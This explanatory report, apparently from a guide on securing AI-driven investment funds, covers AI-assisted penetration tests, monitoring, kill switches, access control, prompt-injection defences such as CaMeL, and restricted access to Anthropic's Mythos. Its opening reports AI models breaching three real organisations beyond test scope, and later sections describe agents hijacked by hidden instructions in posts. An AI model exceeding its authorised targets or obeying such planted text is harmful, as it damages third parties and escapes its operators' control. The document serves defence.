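AI models can carry out parts of a penetration test, which makes testing cheaper but can also spread mistakes made in the test. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. If a leading AI developer can make this mistake, a fund shouldn't assume that a testing company's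 standard set-up is safe.

The network should block the testing model from reaching any address outside the agreed targets, because telling the model to stay within them is not enough. Before the test starts, someone other than the tester should confirm that the block works by trying to reach a harmless address outside the boundary. The model should have no working passwords for brokers, banks or clients, and a person should be able to cut its connection without its cooperation. The fund also needs permission from any supplier whose systems are part of the test, such as the company that hosts its language model, because a contract to test the fund doesn't authorize attacks on other companies.

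The contract should state who watches the test, who must report an escape, and who pays for any damage. Insurance can cover some of the cost, but it can't undo a trade or restore another company's confidential data. Tests on live systems, including those under DORA, therefore need closer supervision than tests on a copy. The fund should try the riskiest steps on the copy first.

Testers at an investment firm should send the agent's orders to a simulated broker, since even a small mistaken order in the real market may be impossible to reverse. They should also put false stories only into a private copy of the news feed. If they posted one on a public website to see how the agent reacted, other funds might trade on it, and the test could become market manipulation. After the test, the firm has to delete the false stories from its copy, or a later model may learn from them as if they were real.

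## Continuous monitoring and stopping a model

After a fund tests its system, someone may edit a parameter, a supplier may update a language model, or a data feed may start carrying false prices. Continuous monitoring can detect these changes, but it helps only if someone responds, which may mean stopping the model while the fund still holds positions.

### What to watch at each stage

The invented fund can compare each stage of a decision with a record that the trading agent can't edit.

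| Stage | What the fund checks | Example of a change it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of data | Who sent each item, when, and over which connection | A "news agency" story comes from an unknown address |
| Inputs | Averages, ranges and gaps, compared with past data | One share's price is suddenly 100 times too low |
| Parameters | Whether the live file matches the approved one | An intruder has set a parameter to zero |
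| Model and prompt versions | Which model answered, and the exact text of the prompt | A supplier passes requests to an older model |
| Tool calls | Which tools the agent used, and what they returned | An agent that only reads news tries to edit the ledger |
| Orders | Size, direction and frequency | The agent buys $20 million of the same share five days in a row |
| Positions | The fund's ledger against the custodian's record | The ledger shows $20 million and the custodian holds $40 million |

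Monitoring only orders would miss the zeroed parameter, because it prevented a sale. Comparing the falsified ledger with the custodian's record would have exposed it on the first day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the algorithmic-trading standard described earlier, requires investment firms to make this kind of comparison with their brokers and trading venues, in real time if the data arrive in real time. The fund should fetch the custodian's record with a separate program, since an attacker who controls the agent's tools could falsify both sides of the comparison.

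### Parameter fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code. Changing one model parameter in the file flips about half of the code's bits on average, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a given code.

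When the fund approves a model, a program calculates a fingerprint of the model's file and stores it in the approval record. The trading system recalculates the fingerprint each time it loads the model, and if the two differ, it does not load the file. This check would catch the zeroed parameter before the next order, even if the forecasts looked normal, whereas Two Sigma took nearly two years to discover its employee's changes.

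A mismatch doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. Saving the same numbers in a different order also changes the code, so a fund that keeps parameters in a database has to export them in a fixed order first. The check can also miss tampering if an intruder can edit the approval record or change the parameters in memory after the model has loaded.

The fingerprint can't reveal a bad change that somebody approved. If an analyst persuades a reviewer to accept a file with the zeroed parameter, the live file will match the record. The fingerprint also won't reveal a backdoor that was introduced through the training data before approval.

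When a fund retrains its model often, small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, as ESMA (2026) warns in its guidance. Suppose the fund automatically approves any monthly update that changes the weight on news tone by no more than 5%. Twelve monthly cuts of 5% would take the weight from 0.6 to about 0.32 without breaking the rule. The fund should therefore also compare each update with the last version it fully tested.

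A fund that rents a language model usually has no parameter file to fingerprint, but it can fingerprint its own prompts, record the version name the supplier reports, and have the model score the same 50 old articles every morning. If the average score moves more than usual, the model has probably changed.

### Two hundred false alarms

An exact match works only when the fund knows the right answer in advance. Otherwise, the fund needs a detector to flag events that look suspicious, and such detectors raise false alarms.

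Suppose the fund's software logs 20,000 changes to files, prompts and settings in a month, and 2 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. It raises 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 true alarms on average, and 0.01 × 19,998, or about 200, false ones. The probability that any one alarm is real is

1.98 ÷ (1.98 + 199.98) ≈ 1%

If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the fund spends about 100 hours a month to find two malicious changes. Its staff may well stop looking carefully after the first fifty false alarms. Catching 100% of malicious changes instead of 99% would add only 0.02 true alarms a month. The detector would have to wrongly flag only about one normal change in 10,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

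Suppose the software instead flags every change without a matching approval record. If both malicious changes lack approval, it catches both. If staff also forgot to record approval for 10 legitimate changes, it raises 12 alarms, of which 2 are real, but the 10 missing records are worth correcting anyway. The check misses any malicious change that was approved. It also doesn't work for news and prices, because nobody approves them in advance.

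Requiring two detectors to agree can still produce false alarms for those inputs, because an unusual day in the market will often set off both. If both had the error rates above and their errors were independent, they would jointly flag only about 2 of the 19,998 normal events and still catch 98% of the malicious ones.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that investigating alerts is a burden at real firms too. The review looked at market abuse alerts at 10 principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, so it isn't direct evidence about asset managers. In some cases, a few staff had to handle a large volume of alerts. Firms without formal procedures often took longer to investigate and close them. The FCA gave no figures for these delays or for the share of real abuse that the alerts caught.

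Some of the firms reviewed random samples of closed alerts again. This can reveal alerts that staff wrongly dismissed, but not attacks that raised no alert. To measure how often staff miss such attacks, the fund could secretly make harmless unapproved changes and record how many they catch and how quickly. Even if staff caught all 30 changes made in a year, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

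### Market change, model decay or attack

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how well those inputs predict returns. To detect it, the fund compares recent data with a reference period. Suppose the tone of news articles averaged 0.02 in the reference period, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the latest 100 articles average −0.06. The standard error is 0.20 ÷ √100 = 0.02, so the drop of 0.08 is four standard errors. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance if the articles were independent. But if the 100 articles repeat only 10 separate stories, the standard error is about 0.063, and a drop of 0.08 could easily happen by chance.

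Even a clear drop has several possible explanations. The economy may have worsened, the news supplier may have changed its mix of sources, or somebody may be planting false stories. Falling accuracy is just as ambiguous. It can come from an attack or from model decay, in which a pattern the model relied on disappears, perhaps because other funds have started trading on it.

A second data source helps distinguish between these explanations. If the main feed shows a share at $95 and an independent feed shows $100, the price probably hasn't fallen, and the fund should look for a fault or tampering in the main feed. If both show $95, a false price is much less likely. Comparing sources is less reliable for news, as the Emulex hoax showed.

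The fund can also run a simpler model alongside the main one, such as a linear model with three inputs and parameters stored elsewhere. On the Tuesday of the inquiry, the main model with the zeroed parameter still forecasts +2%, while the simple model's forecast drops to −1%. If the two normally differ by about 0.8 points, a gap of 3 points is worth investigating. False data in a shared feed would distort both forecasts, so the simple model should use the second source if possible.

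| Cause | Two data sources | Parameter fingerprint | Main and simple models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market change | Agree | Matches | Both may become less accurate |
| Model decay | Agree | Matches | Main model may lose its advantage |
| False prices in one feed | Disagree | Matches | Disagree if they use different feeds |
| Planted story | May agree, if outlets copy it | Matches | Disagree if the simple model ignores news |
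| Unapproved parameter change | Agree | Differs | May disagree only on certain days |

These are tendencies, and a planted story can match genuine news in every column. Some disagreement between the models is also normal, because the fund wouldn't need the main model if it always agreed with the simple one. A large gap is therefore a reason to delay or shrink an order while someone checks, but not proof of an attack.

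An attacker can also change the data gradually. If the reference period is always the last three months, the false data soon become part of what counts as normal. Keeping a second, fixed reference period from the last full test makes this attack harder, but it also produces more alarms as the market itself changes.

### How a kill switch works

A slow response can be very expensive. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage and trading firm, traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. According to FinanceFeeds' *MiFID II contains Europe’s very draconian approach toward algo trading*, the firm lost $440 million before tax, or almost $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, a stop after ten minutes would have saved about $340 million. A hijacked agent that could send orders that fast could do similar damage, although Knight was not an asset manager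 and its losses did not come from an attack.

A kill switch belongs in ordinary software between the agent and the broker. At the invented fund, it could work like this:

1. The switch blocks all new orders from the agent.
2. It cancels the agent's orders that have not yet traded. If it did this before blocking new orders, the agent could simply send them again.
3. Staff ask the broker which orders traded before the cancellation arrived.
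4. They compare the fund's positions with the custodian's record and decide what to do with each one.
5. They restart the agent only after they have found the cause.

The first two steps, like the order freeze in the simulated market, can't wait for a language model. Wang and Saxena estimate that an agent that trades daily needs to react within about ten seconds, and a high-frequency system within a tenth of a millisecond. They also cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a supplier of compliance software, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure doesn't separate the two gaps, and it may not apply to asset managers.

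Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it, so the trader in charge and the risk staff should each be able to use the switch alone, at any hour, while a restart should need two people. The agent should not be able to disable the switch. If a supplier runs the agent, ESMA says the contract should let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent. Citibank's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services News and Views* (2016) explains that, under the EU rules, brokers that give clients direct electronic access to a market must also be able to stop those clients' orders.

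An attacker who can trigger the switch that stops the model can prevent the fund from selling when it most needs to. For example, if a sharp fall in one price feed stops trading automatically, a false price in that feed is enough to trigger the stop. Checking a second feed first makes this harder but delays the stop.

### Stopping with open positions

Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades. Suppose the agent has sold $6 million of a planned $15 million of stock when someone stops it. The fund still holds the other $9 million. If the agent was right to sell and the share price then falls 5%, the stop costs the fund $450,000.

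Stopping an agent halfway through a hedge can be worse than letting it finish. An agent might buy $10 million of one company's shares and sell short $10 million of a competitor's, so that a move in the whole market has little effect on the fund. If it is stopped after the purchase but before the short sale, a 3% fall in the market costs the fund about $300,000 that the hedge would have offset. Selling everything at once is also risky, because a rushed sale pushes down the price.

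The fund therefore has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it stops the agent. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $20,000 on average, and stopping a real attack saves $1.5 million, the extra loss in the zeroed-parameter example. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, stopping pays when

p × $1,500,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000

which is when p is above about 1.3%. An alarm from the detector described earlier, with its 1% chance of being real, falls just short of this. Holding one order for ten minutes while someone checks might cost only $2,000, and that pays at any probability above 0.13%. A fingerprint mismatch with no approval record is much stronger evidence and would normally justify a full stop.

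The European Commission requires investment firms to plan for these problems. They must have a policy on when to use the kill switch and other arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions. They must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. They must also review and test these plans every year.

### Who must have alerts and a kill switch in the EU

The same regulation requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel only a faulty agent's orders.

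While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor them in real time for signs of disorderly trading. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and considers that an IT department lacks the powers to challenge them. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, and a response must follow "as soon as possible". An agent that makes a bad investment through orders of ordinary size may never trigger an alert.

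ESMA considers trading algorithmic, and so subject to these rules, if a computer sets any part of the order beyond where to send it, even if a trader must authorise each order. An algorithm that only points out an opportunity to a trader doesn't count, unless the execution is algorithmic. The invented fund's agent proposes the size of each order, so its trading would count if the fund were a firm covered by the rules. ESMA's guidance isn't binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

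These duties, like the testing duties in the same regulation, don't apply directly to most fund managers. If a client with direct electronic access is not an investment firm under the EU rules, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for the client's compliance. The broker must then monitor the fund's orders and be able to stop them, but it can't see the fund's parameters, prompts or news feed.

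## Restricting access to models, data and orders

The fund has to protect the parts of its system that the broker can't see. Access control can prevent someone from changing a model, whereas monitoring only detects the change afterwards. It relies mainly on two principles. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions needed for its task. Separation of duties means requiring different people to propose, approve and carry out a change.

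### The Clark-Wilson model

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, turned these principles into rules for software. The US military's criteria for secure computers dealt mainly with secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about integrity, which means preventing anyone, including authorized users, from improperly altering records.

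Their model separates protected data, which must always be valid, from everything else, such as whatever a user types in. Its main rules are:

- Only approved programs may change protected data.
- Each permission names a person, a program and the data that the person may change with that program.
- No one person may hold the permissions for a whole change.
- Every program writes to a log that users can add to but not edit.
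- A program that takes in outside data must either turn it into valid data or reject it.
- Whoever approves a program or grants permission to use it may not use it themselves.

Under the second rule, a researcher at the invented fund could run one program, which submits proposals, on the models their own team built, rather than having general write access to the parameter database.

Nash and Poland examined a widely used product that protects financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible separation of duties even though it failed the Clark-Wilson rules. They also described a dynamic form of separation that real businesses use. Either of two employees can propose or approve changes, but neither can do both on the same change, whereas a fixed rule assigns each employee one job. The dynamic rule suits a fund with only three researchers.

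### From proposal to release

Suppose a researcher wants to cut the weight on news tone from 0.6 to 0.5. The change could go through five steps:

1. The researcher edits a copy of the model and submits the new parameter file, with a reason and test results.
2. Software calculates the file's fingerprint and picks a reviewer at random from outside the model's team.
3. The reviewer reruns the tests, compares the new forecasts with those of the fund's other models, and approves or rejects that exact file.
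4. An engineer starts the release program, which alone can write to the live parameters. It checks the approval and the fingerprint, then installs the file after the market closes.
5. The program logs who did each step and keeps the old file, so that the fund can return to it.

A ticket without the third step is only a record, because a dishonest employee can write a plausible ticket or skip it, and the database accepts the change either way. A ticket works as a control only if someone can refuse it and software blocks the change until that person agrees. Two Sigma's tickets met neither condition. The fourth step would also have prevented Two Sigma's May 2022 accident, which, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, affected an entire volume of parameters.

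Choosing the reviewer at random makes collusion harder. If one employee in 200 would make a dishonest change, and employees' honesty is independent, both people in a random pair will be dishonest once in 40,000 times. A proposer who can choose the reviewer may pick an accomplice, or a junior colleague who won't object. Honest reviewers can also approve files without reading them, and a reviewer who misses half of all bad changes only halves the risk.

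### Who may do what

The invented fund could divide its permissions like this:

| Role | May read | May change or start | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Past market data, the team's own models | Proposals, and reviews of other teams' proposals | Live parameters, client records, orders |
| Engineer | System logs and test data | Release of an approved file, return to the previous one | Contents of parameter files, client records, orders |
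| Portfolio manager | Forecasts and holdings for their own funds | Orders within the limits | Parameters, the limits themselves, other funds' clients |
| Reading agent | Approved news sources and public filings | One score per document | Holdings, the ledger, brokers |
| Order system | Approved orders, positions and limits | Orders to brokers within the limits | News, prompts, parameters |

The reading agent can't leak the fund's holdings because it has no access to them, but this also means it can't give priority to news about companies the fund owns. The fund could instead give the agent a list of 300 companies to follow, most of which the fund doesn't hold.

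A firm with five employees can't fill every role with a different person. It should at least keep two of these separations: nobody approves their own model change, and no program that reads outside text can send orders. For other tasks, it could have an outside accountant or consultant look through the log each month.

### Client records and inside information

A research assistant built on a language model usually relies on search software, which splits the fund's documents into passages, finds those most relevant to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. If the software can read every document, anyone who can question the assistant can, in effect, read them too. For example, an analyst who asks about a company's prospects may get an answer based on a client's letter or a confidential merger file.

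Permission-aware search attaches each document's access list to every passage taken from it. Before searching, the software checks which passages the user may read and excludes the rest. Instructing the model not to reveal confidential passages is a much weaker protection, because the passages are already in the prompt and a hidden instruction may cause the model to reveal them. The access lists also have to stay current. If the software copies them only once a week, an analyst who changes teams on Monday may keep the old team's access until the weekend.

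Summaries need the same access restrictions as the documents they draw on. A model's parameters have no access list, so once a model has been trained on a restricted document, the fund can't reliably stop it from using that document in answers to people who aren't allowed to read it. The safest course is to leave restricted documents out of the training data.

Inside information needs a stricter barrier because trading on it is illegal. Suppose the hypothetical fund's manager also runs a loan fund, whose staff learn privately that a borrower is about to miss a payment. If the share-trading agent finds their file on the borrower and then sells the borrower's shares, the firm could face legal trouble even if no person on the trading side read the file. A search reply saying that three relevant documents are restricted would also suggest that the firm has private information about the borrower,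 so the search should return the same result as if the documents did not exist.

Suppliers advertise this kind of separation to managers. Anthropic launched a plug-in for financial advisers in September 2026, with BlackRock among its partners. Spear's' *Anthropic plans ‘additional waves’ of Claude for financial advisers* reports that Drew Parker, who leads Anthropic's financial services work, told a company webinar the following month that advisers who share a licence can't see each other's material, and that each user reaches only the data their own connections allow. He also said that nobody at Anthropic can see what users enter. These are a seller's assurances, so a fund should check them for each model it uses. The 30-day retention described earlier for Fable is also the default for Mythos, with possible exceptions for enterprise customers, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude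 Mythos?* (2026).

A fund can also keep its most sensitive text away from suppliers by running a small model on its own hardware. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* describes new models small enough to run on a laptop or a single chip. The article is about banks, but a fund could test whether such a model scores its documents well enough.

### Expiring keys and suppliers' accounts

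A program usually proves its identity with a secret key. Developers often leave these keys in code or settings files, where they may stay valid for years. A short-lived credential is a key that expires soon after it is issued. For example, the reading agent could get a new key for each batch of documents, valid for 15 minutes and only for that batch. A thief who finds a key at a random point in its life can use a one-year key for about six months on average, but a 15-minute key for only seven or eight minutes.

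Making keys expire does little against an intruder who controls the program that requests them, because the intruder can keep requesting new ones. Limiting what each key allows then matters more, because a key that can only fetch articles can't send an order, however often the intruder renews it.

Suppliers' engineers sometimes need access to the fund's systems to repair a data feed or trading program. The fund can keep their accounts switched off until a repair is needed, then switch one on for a named engineer, on one system, for two hours. The engineer shouldn't be able to extend the time without the fund's approval.

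Maddox, Lee and Hirst, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, recommend that firms strengthen suppliers' contractual duties to report software flaws and security incidents. They also recommend dividing networks into separate segments and holding less data. For example, if a fund never sends client names to a supplier, the supplier can't leak them.

### Why a reading agent shouldn't send orders

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as text in the same prompt, and it can't reliably tell them apart. If an agent reads public posts and can also send orders, anyone who can publish a post may be able to trigger an order. Tests by Na and colleagues showed that such posts can change an agent's decisions.

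The Clark-Wilson rule on outside data requires a program to either convert the data into a valid form or reject it. Ordinary software can check a price, for example by rejecting a negative number, but nobody can guarantee that a language model will reject every hidden instruction in an article. The fund can still restrict what the model passes on.

At the hypothetical fund, the reading agent could return only a company code, a score from −1 to +1 and the article's reference number. The receiving program would reject anything else. An instruction in an article to sell the whole holding couldn't get through, but it might still push the score to −1. The portfolio program should therefore limit how far one article, or one source, can change a holding.

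Fixed formats also help stop hidden instructions from spreading between agents. Suppose ten agents read a shared channel, and each has a 15% chance of following a hidden instruction and posting it again. One compromised agent then compromises 1.5 others on average, and each of those can compromise more. If the chance is below 10%, the spread tends to die out. Wang and Saxena conclude that published injection rates are high enough for an outbreak among ten readers, even for the most resistant frontier model in one benchmark.

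Researchers have tested a more flexible way to separate reading from acting, though not on investment tasks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system with two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and it can only supply values that the program asks for, such as a date or an amount. A hidden instruction in that text can't add a step, because the first model never reads it. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against fixed rules, which might, for example, forbid payments to an account number found in an email.

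CaMeL completed 77% of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. It also used two to three times as much text, which raises the cost of using a hosted model. CaMeL performs worst when the next step depends on what a document contains. This is common in investment research, for example when a filing mentions a lawsuit and the agent then looks for the court record, so a trading agent's completion rate might fall by more than seven percentage points.

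CaMeL also can't detect false stories, so a false report of an inquiry can still produce a low score, which reaches the portfolio program by the approved route.

### A cap on daily sales

The order system can also enforce hard limits, like those in the simulated market. Suppose an attacker hijacks the invented fund's trading agent and tries to sell the whole $40 million holding. If the system caps daily sales of any one stock at 2% of the fund's $500 million in assets, the agent can sell only $10 million that day.

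The cap also makes the attack less profitable. In the earlier example, a $15 million sale lowered the price by 1%. If the effect is proportional to the size of the sale, selling $40 million lowers the price by about 2.7%, and selling $10 million by about 0.7%. The cap therefore reduces the gain on a $4 million bet on a fall from about $107,000 to about $27,000. With the same $15,000 in costs and $500,000 penalty as before, the attack is profitable only if the probability of detection is below about 2%, compared with 18% without the cap.

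But the cap fails to stop an attacker who:

- sells $10 million a day and gets rid of the whole holding in four days
- sells $10 million of each of ten stocks, or $100 million in one day
- makes the fund buy too much of a stock
- bets against the stock through options or futures
- prevents a sale that the fund should have made, as with the zeroed parameter

The fund can close some of these gaps with a limit on total daily trading, another on trading over five days, and a cap on purchases. It should apply each limit to its combined trading across all brokers and count options and futures as well as shares. It should calculate the limits from the custodian's record. If the purchase cap depended on a ledger that the agent could falsify, a false entry showing $2 billion in assets would raise the cap to $40 million.

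The fund must also decide how to handle an order above the cap. If the cap is $10 million, reducing a $40 million order to that amount still gives the attacker the largest trade the rule allows. Rejecting the whole order and alerting a person is safer, but an attacker who knows the cap can order exactly $10 million. The fund should therefore restrict who can read the limits as well as who can change them.

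The cap would also have blocked $5 million of the $15 million sale that the fund wanted to make on the Tuesday of the inquiry. The fund would have had to wait until Wednesday to sell the rest, and if the share had opened 10% lower, the delay would have cost $500,000. The fund could allow larger sales if two people approve them and neither of them can change the cap.

An attacker may then target those two people. Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos* mentions that the Italian private bank Fideuram transferred €95 million to fraudsters who impersonated senior executives and a lawyer. Approvers should therefore check unusual requests by calling a number they already have.

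### Which financial firms got Mythos

AI developers also restrict access to models that could help intruders. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) names Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first partners to get access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

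Other large US banks soon gained access to Mythos. CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (20 April) reported that the chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had confirmed their banks' access. Unnamed sources said that Bank of America and Citigroup had it too. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) had reported plans to give British banks access four days earlier.

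These reports name no independent asset manager. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have large asset-management arms, which may benefit from the banks' security work. Some supervisors also had to wait for access. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve called in bank chief executives in April to warn them about the model, but lacked access to it for at least three months.

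On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations in over 15 countries would join the roughly 50 initial partners. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The hypothetical $500 million fund would fall far short of qualifying, though one of its software suppliers might qualify.

By November, organisations could apply for access. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, says that approved security and life sciences organisations can use the version released on 9 November. Anthropic directs firms that want it for general software or knowledge work to Fable or Opus. But its enterprise customers can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. An asset manager with an enterprise contract may therefore be able to have Mythos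 check its code without full access to the model.

### Time to repair software

The case for limited release is that defenders need time before attackers get similar tools. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. It said its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When the partners repair widely used software, every fund that installs the update benefits, including funds without access to Mythos.

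Finding flaws faster helps little if repairs don't keep up. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws. Cybernews reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to repair flaws that AI models had found, on top of 3,000 people already working in that area. A spokesperson for the EU's cybersecurity agency told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing repairs could become "structurally inadequate".

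Some of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest. The figure of 10,000 flaws, for example, comes from Anthropic. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, warned that the developers of these models also want to sell the bank their services.

Limiting a model's release may also fail to keep outsiders from using it. PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos around the time Anthropic announced its plans. They kept using it, though apparently not for hacking. The account comes from one unnamed source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. If the account is accurate, Anthropic couldn't be sure that only its partners had early access to the model.

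### Managers without access

The American Banker opinion article *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers* argues that giving these models only to institutions large enough to be launch partners would make the financial system more fragile, because everyone faces the risk. It calls for FS-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing body, to tell smaller banks quickly about newly found flaws. Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage. But Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, said he thought it was right to limit access for now, although everyone was trying to get it.

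The objection applies more strongly to a small manager when the flaw is in the fund's own software. If a large partner finds a flaw in an operating system that millions of people use, the fund is also protected once it installs the repair. But nobody outside the fund is likely to examine the program that loads its prices or checks its orders, so the fund is at a disadvantage there without access.

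The price of Mythos would not be the main obstacle. TrustList gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. If the fund's code is 2 million tokens long, having the model read it ten times and write a million tokens of reports costs $200. If the reports list 50 possible flaws and an engineer who costs $125 an hour spends four hours on each, the engineer's time costs $25,000, or 1% of the fund's annual revenue.

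On 23 October 2026, OpenAI and a trade association for US community banks announced subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools for eligible members, according to Business News This Week's *ICBA, OpenAI Announce Strategic Alliance to Bring Frontier AI Cybersecurity Capabilities*. The offer does not cover asset managers, but in the meantime they can scan their code with publicly available models, as Claude Security did in June.

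### Slower research and emergency repairs

Reviewing every model change slows research. Suppose the invented fund makes 40 improvements a year, each worth $50,000 a year, and review delays each by one trading day. The delay costs about $200 per change, or $8,000 in total. If each review takes three hours at $125 an hour, the reviewers' time costs another $15,000. Review is worth the total of $23,000 if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1.5 million loss, as in the zeroed-parameter example, by at least about 1.5 percentage points.

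The result would be different for a fast-trading firm whose signals lose their value within days, because it could lose much of the benefit of a change by delaying it a day. Such a firm could let researchers make small changes within a tested range and require review only for changes outside it. It would then also have to limit the total of these small changes.

In an emergency, whoever uses the kill switch should also be able to return to the last approved version without waiting for a reviewer. They should not be able to install new parameters alone, because a dishonest employee could then declare an emergency to avoid review. The emergency account can expire after an hour and alert the risk staff as soon as someone opens it, and a second person can check the log the same day.

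Urgent security patches are harder because, as described earlier, the fund must choose between delaying a patch and installing it untested. The fund could first install the patch on a copy of the trading system, run a day of old orders through the copy, and update the live system after the market closes. If attackers are already using the flaw, disconnecting the affected system may be safer than running it unpatched until the evening.

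### Rules on access for asset managers

The EU's rules are the most specific. Under DORA's standard on technology risk, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, firms must follow least privilege and separation of duties. They must review access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. When someone leaves, the firm must withdraw their access without undue delay. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and carry it out. The firm must also document emergency changes, and assess and approve them afterwards. Some smaller firms follow simplified rules instead.

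The EU's algorithmic-trading standard also limits the price, value and volume of orders, though it doesn't apply directly to most fund managers. A firm may override these limits only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the request and a designated person has authorised it.

The British authorities' joint statement of May 2026, described earlier, added no new duties on access.

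Cybernews, citing Reuters, reports that US regulators have asked banks how they limit the authority of AI agents and shut the agents down. Independent managers have more general duties. Registered advisers must have written policies to prevent breaches of the Investment Advisers Act and the misuse of inside information, and must protect clients' personal records. The US market access rule requires limits on orders, but it applies to brokers. The SEC also charged one of the Two Sigma companies with failing to supervise the employee who changed the models, according to Morrison Foerster.
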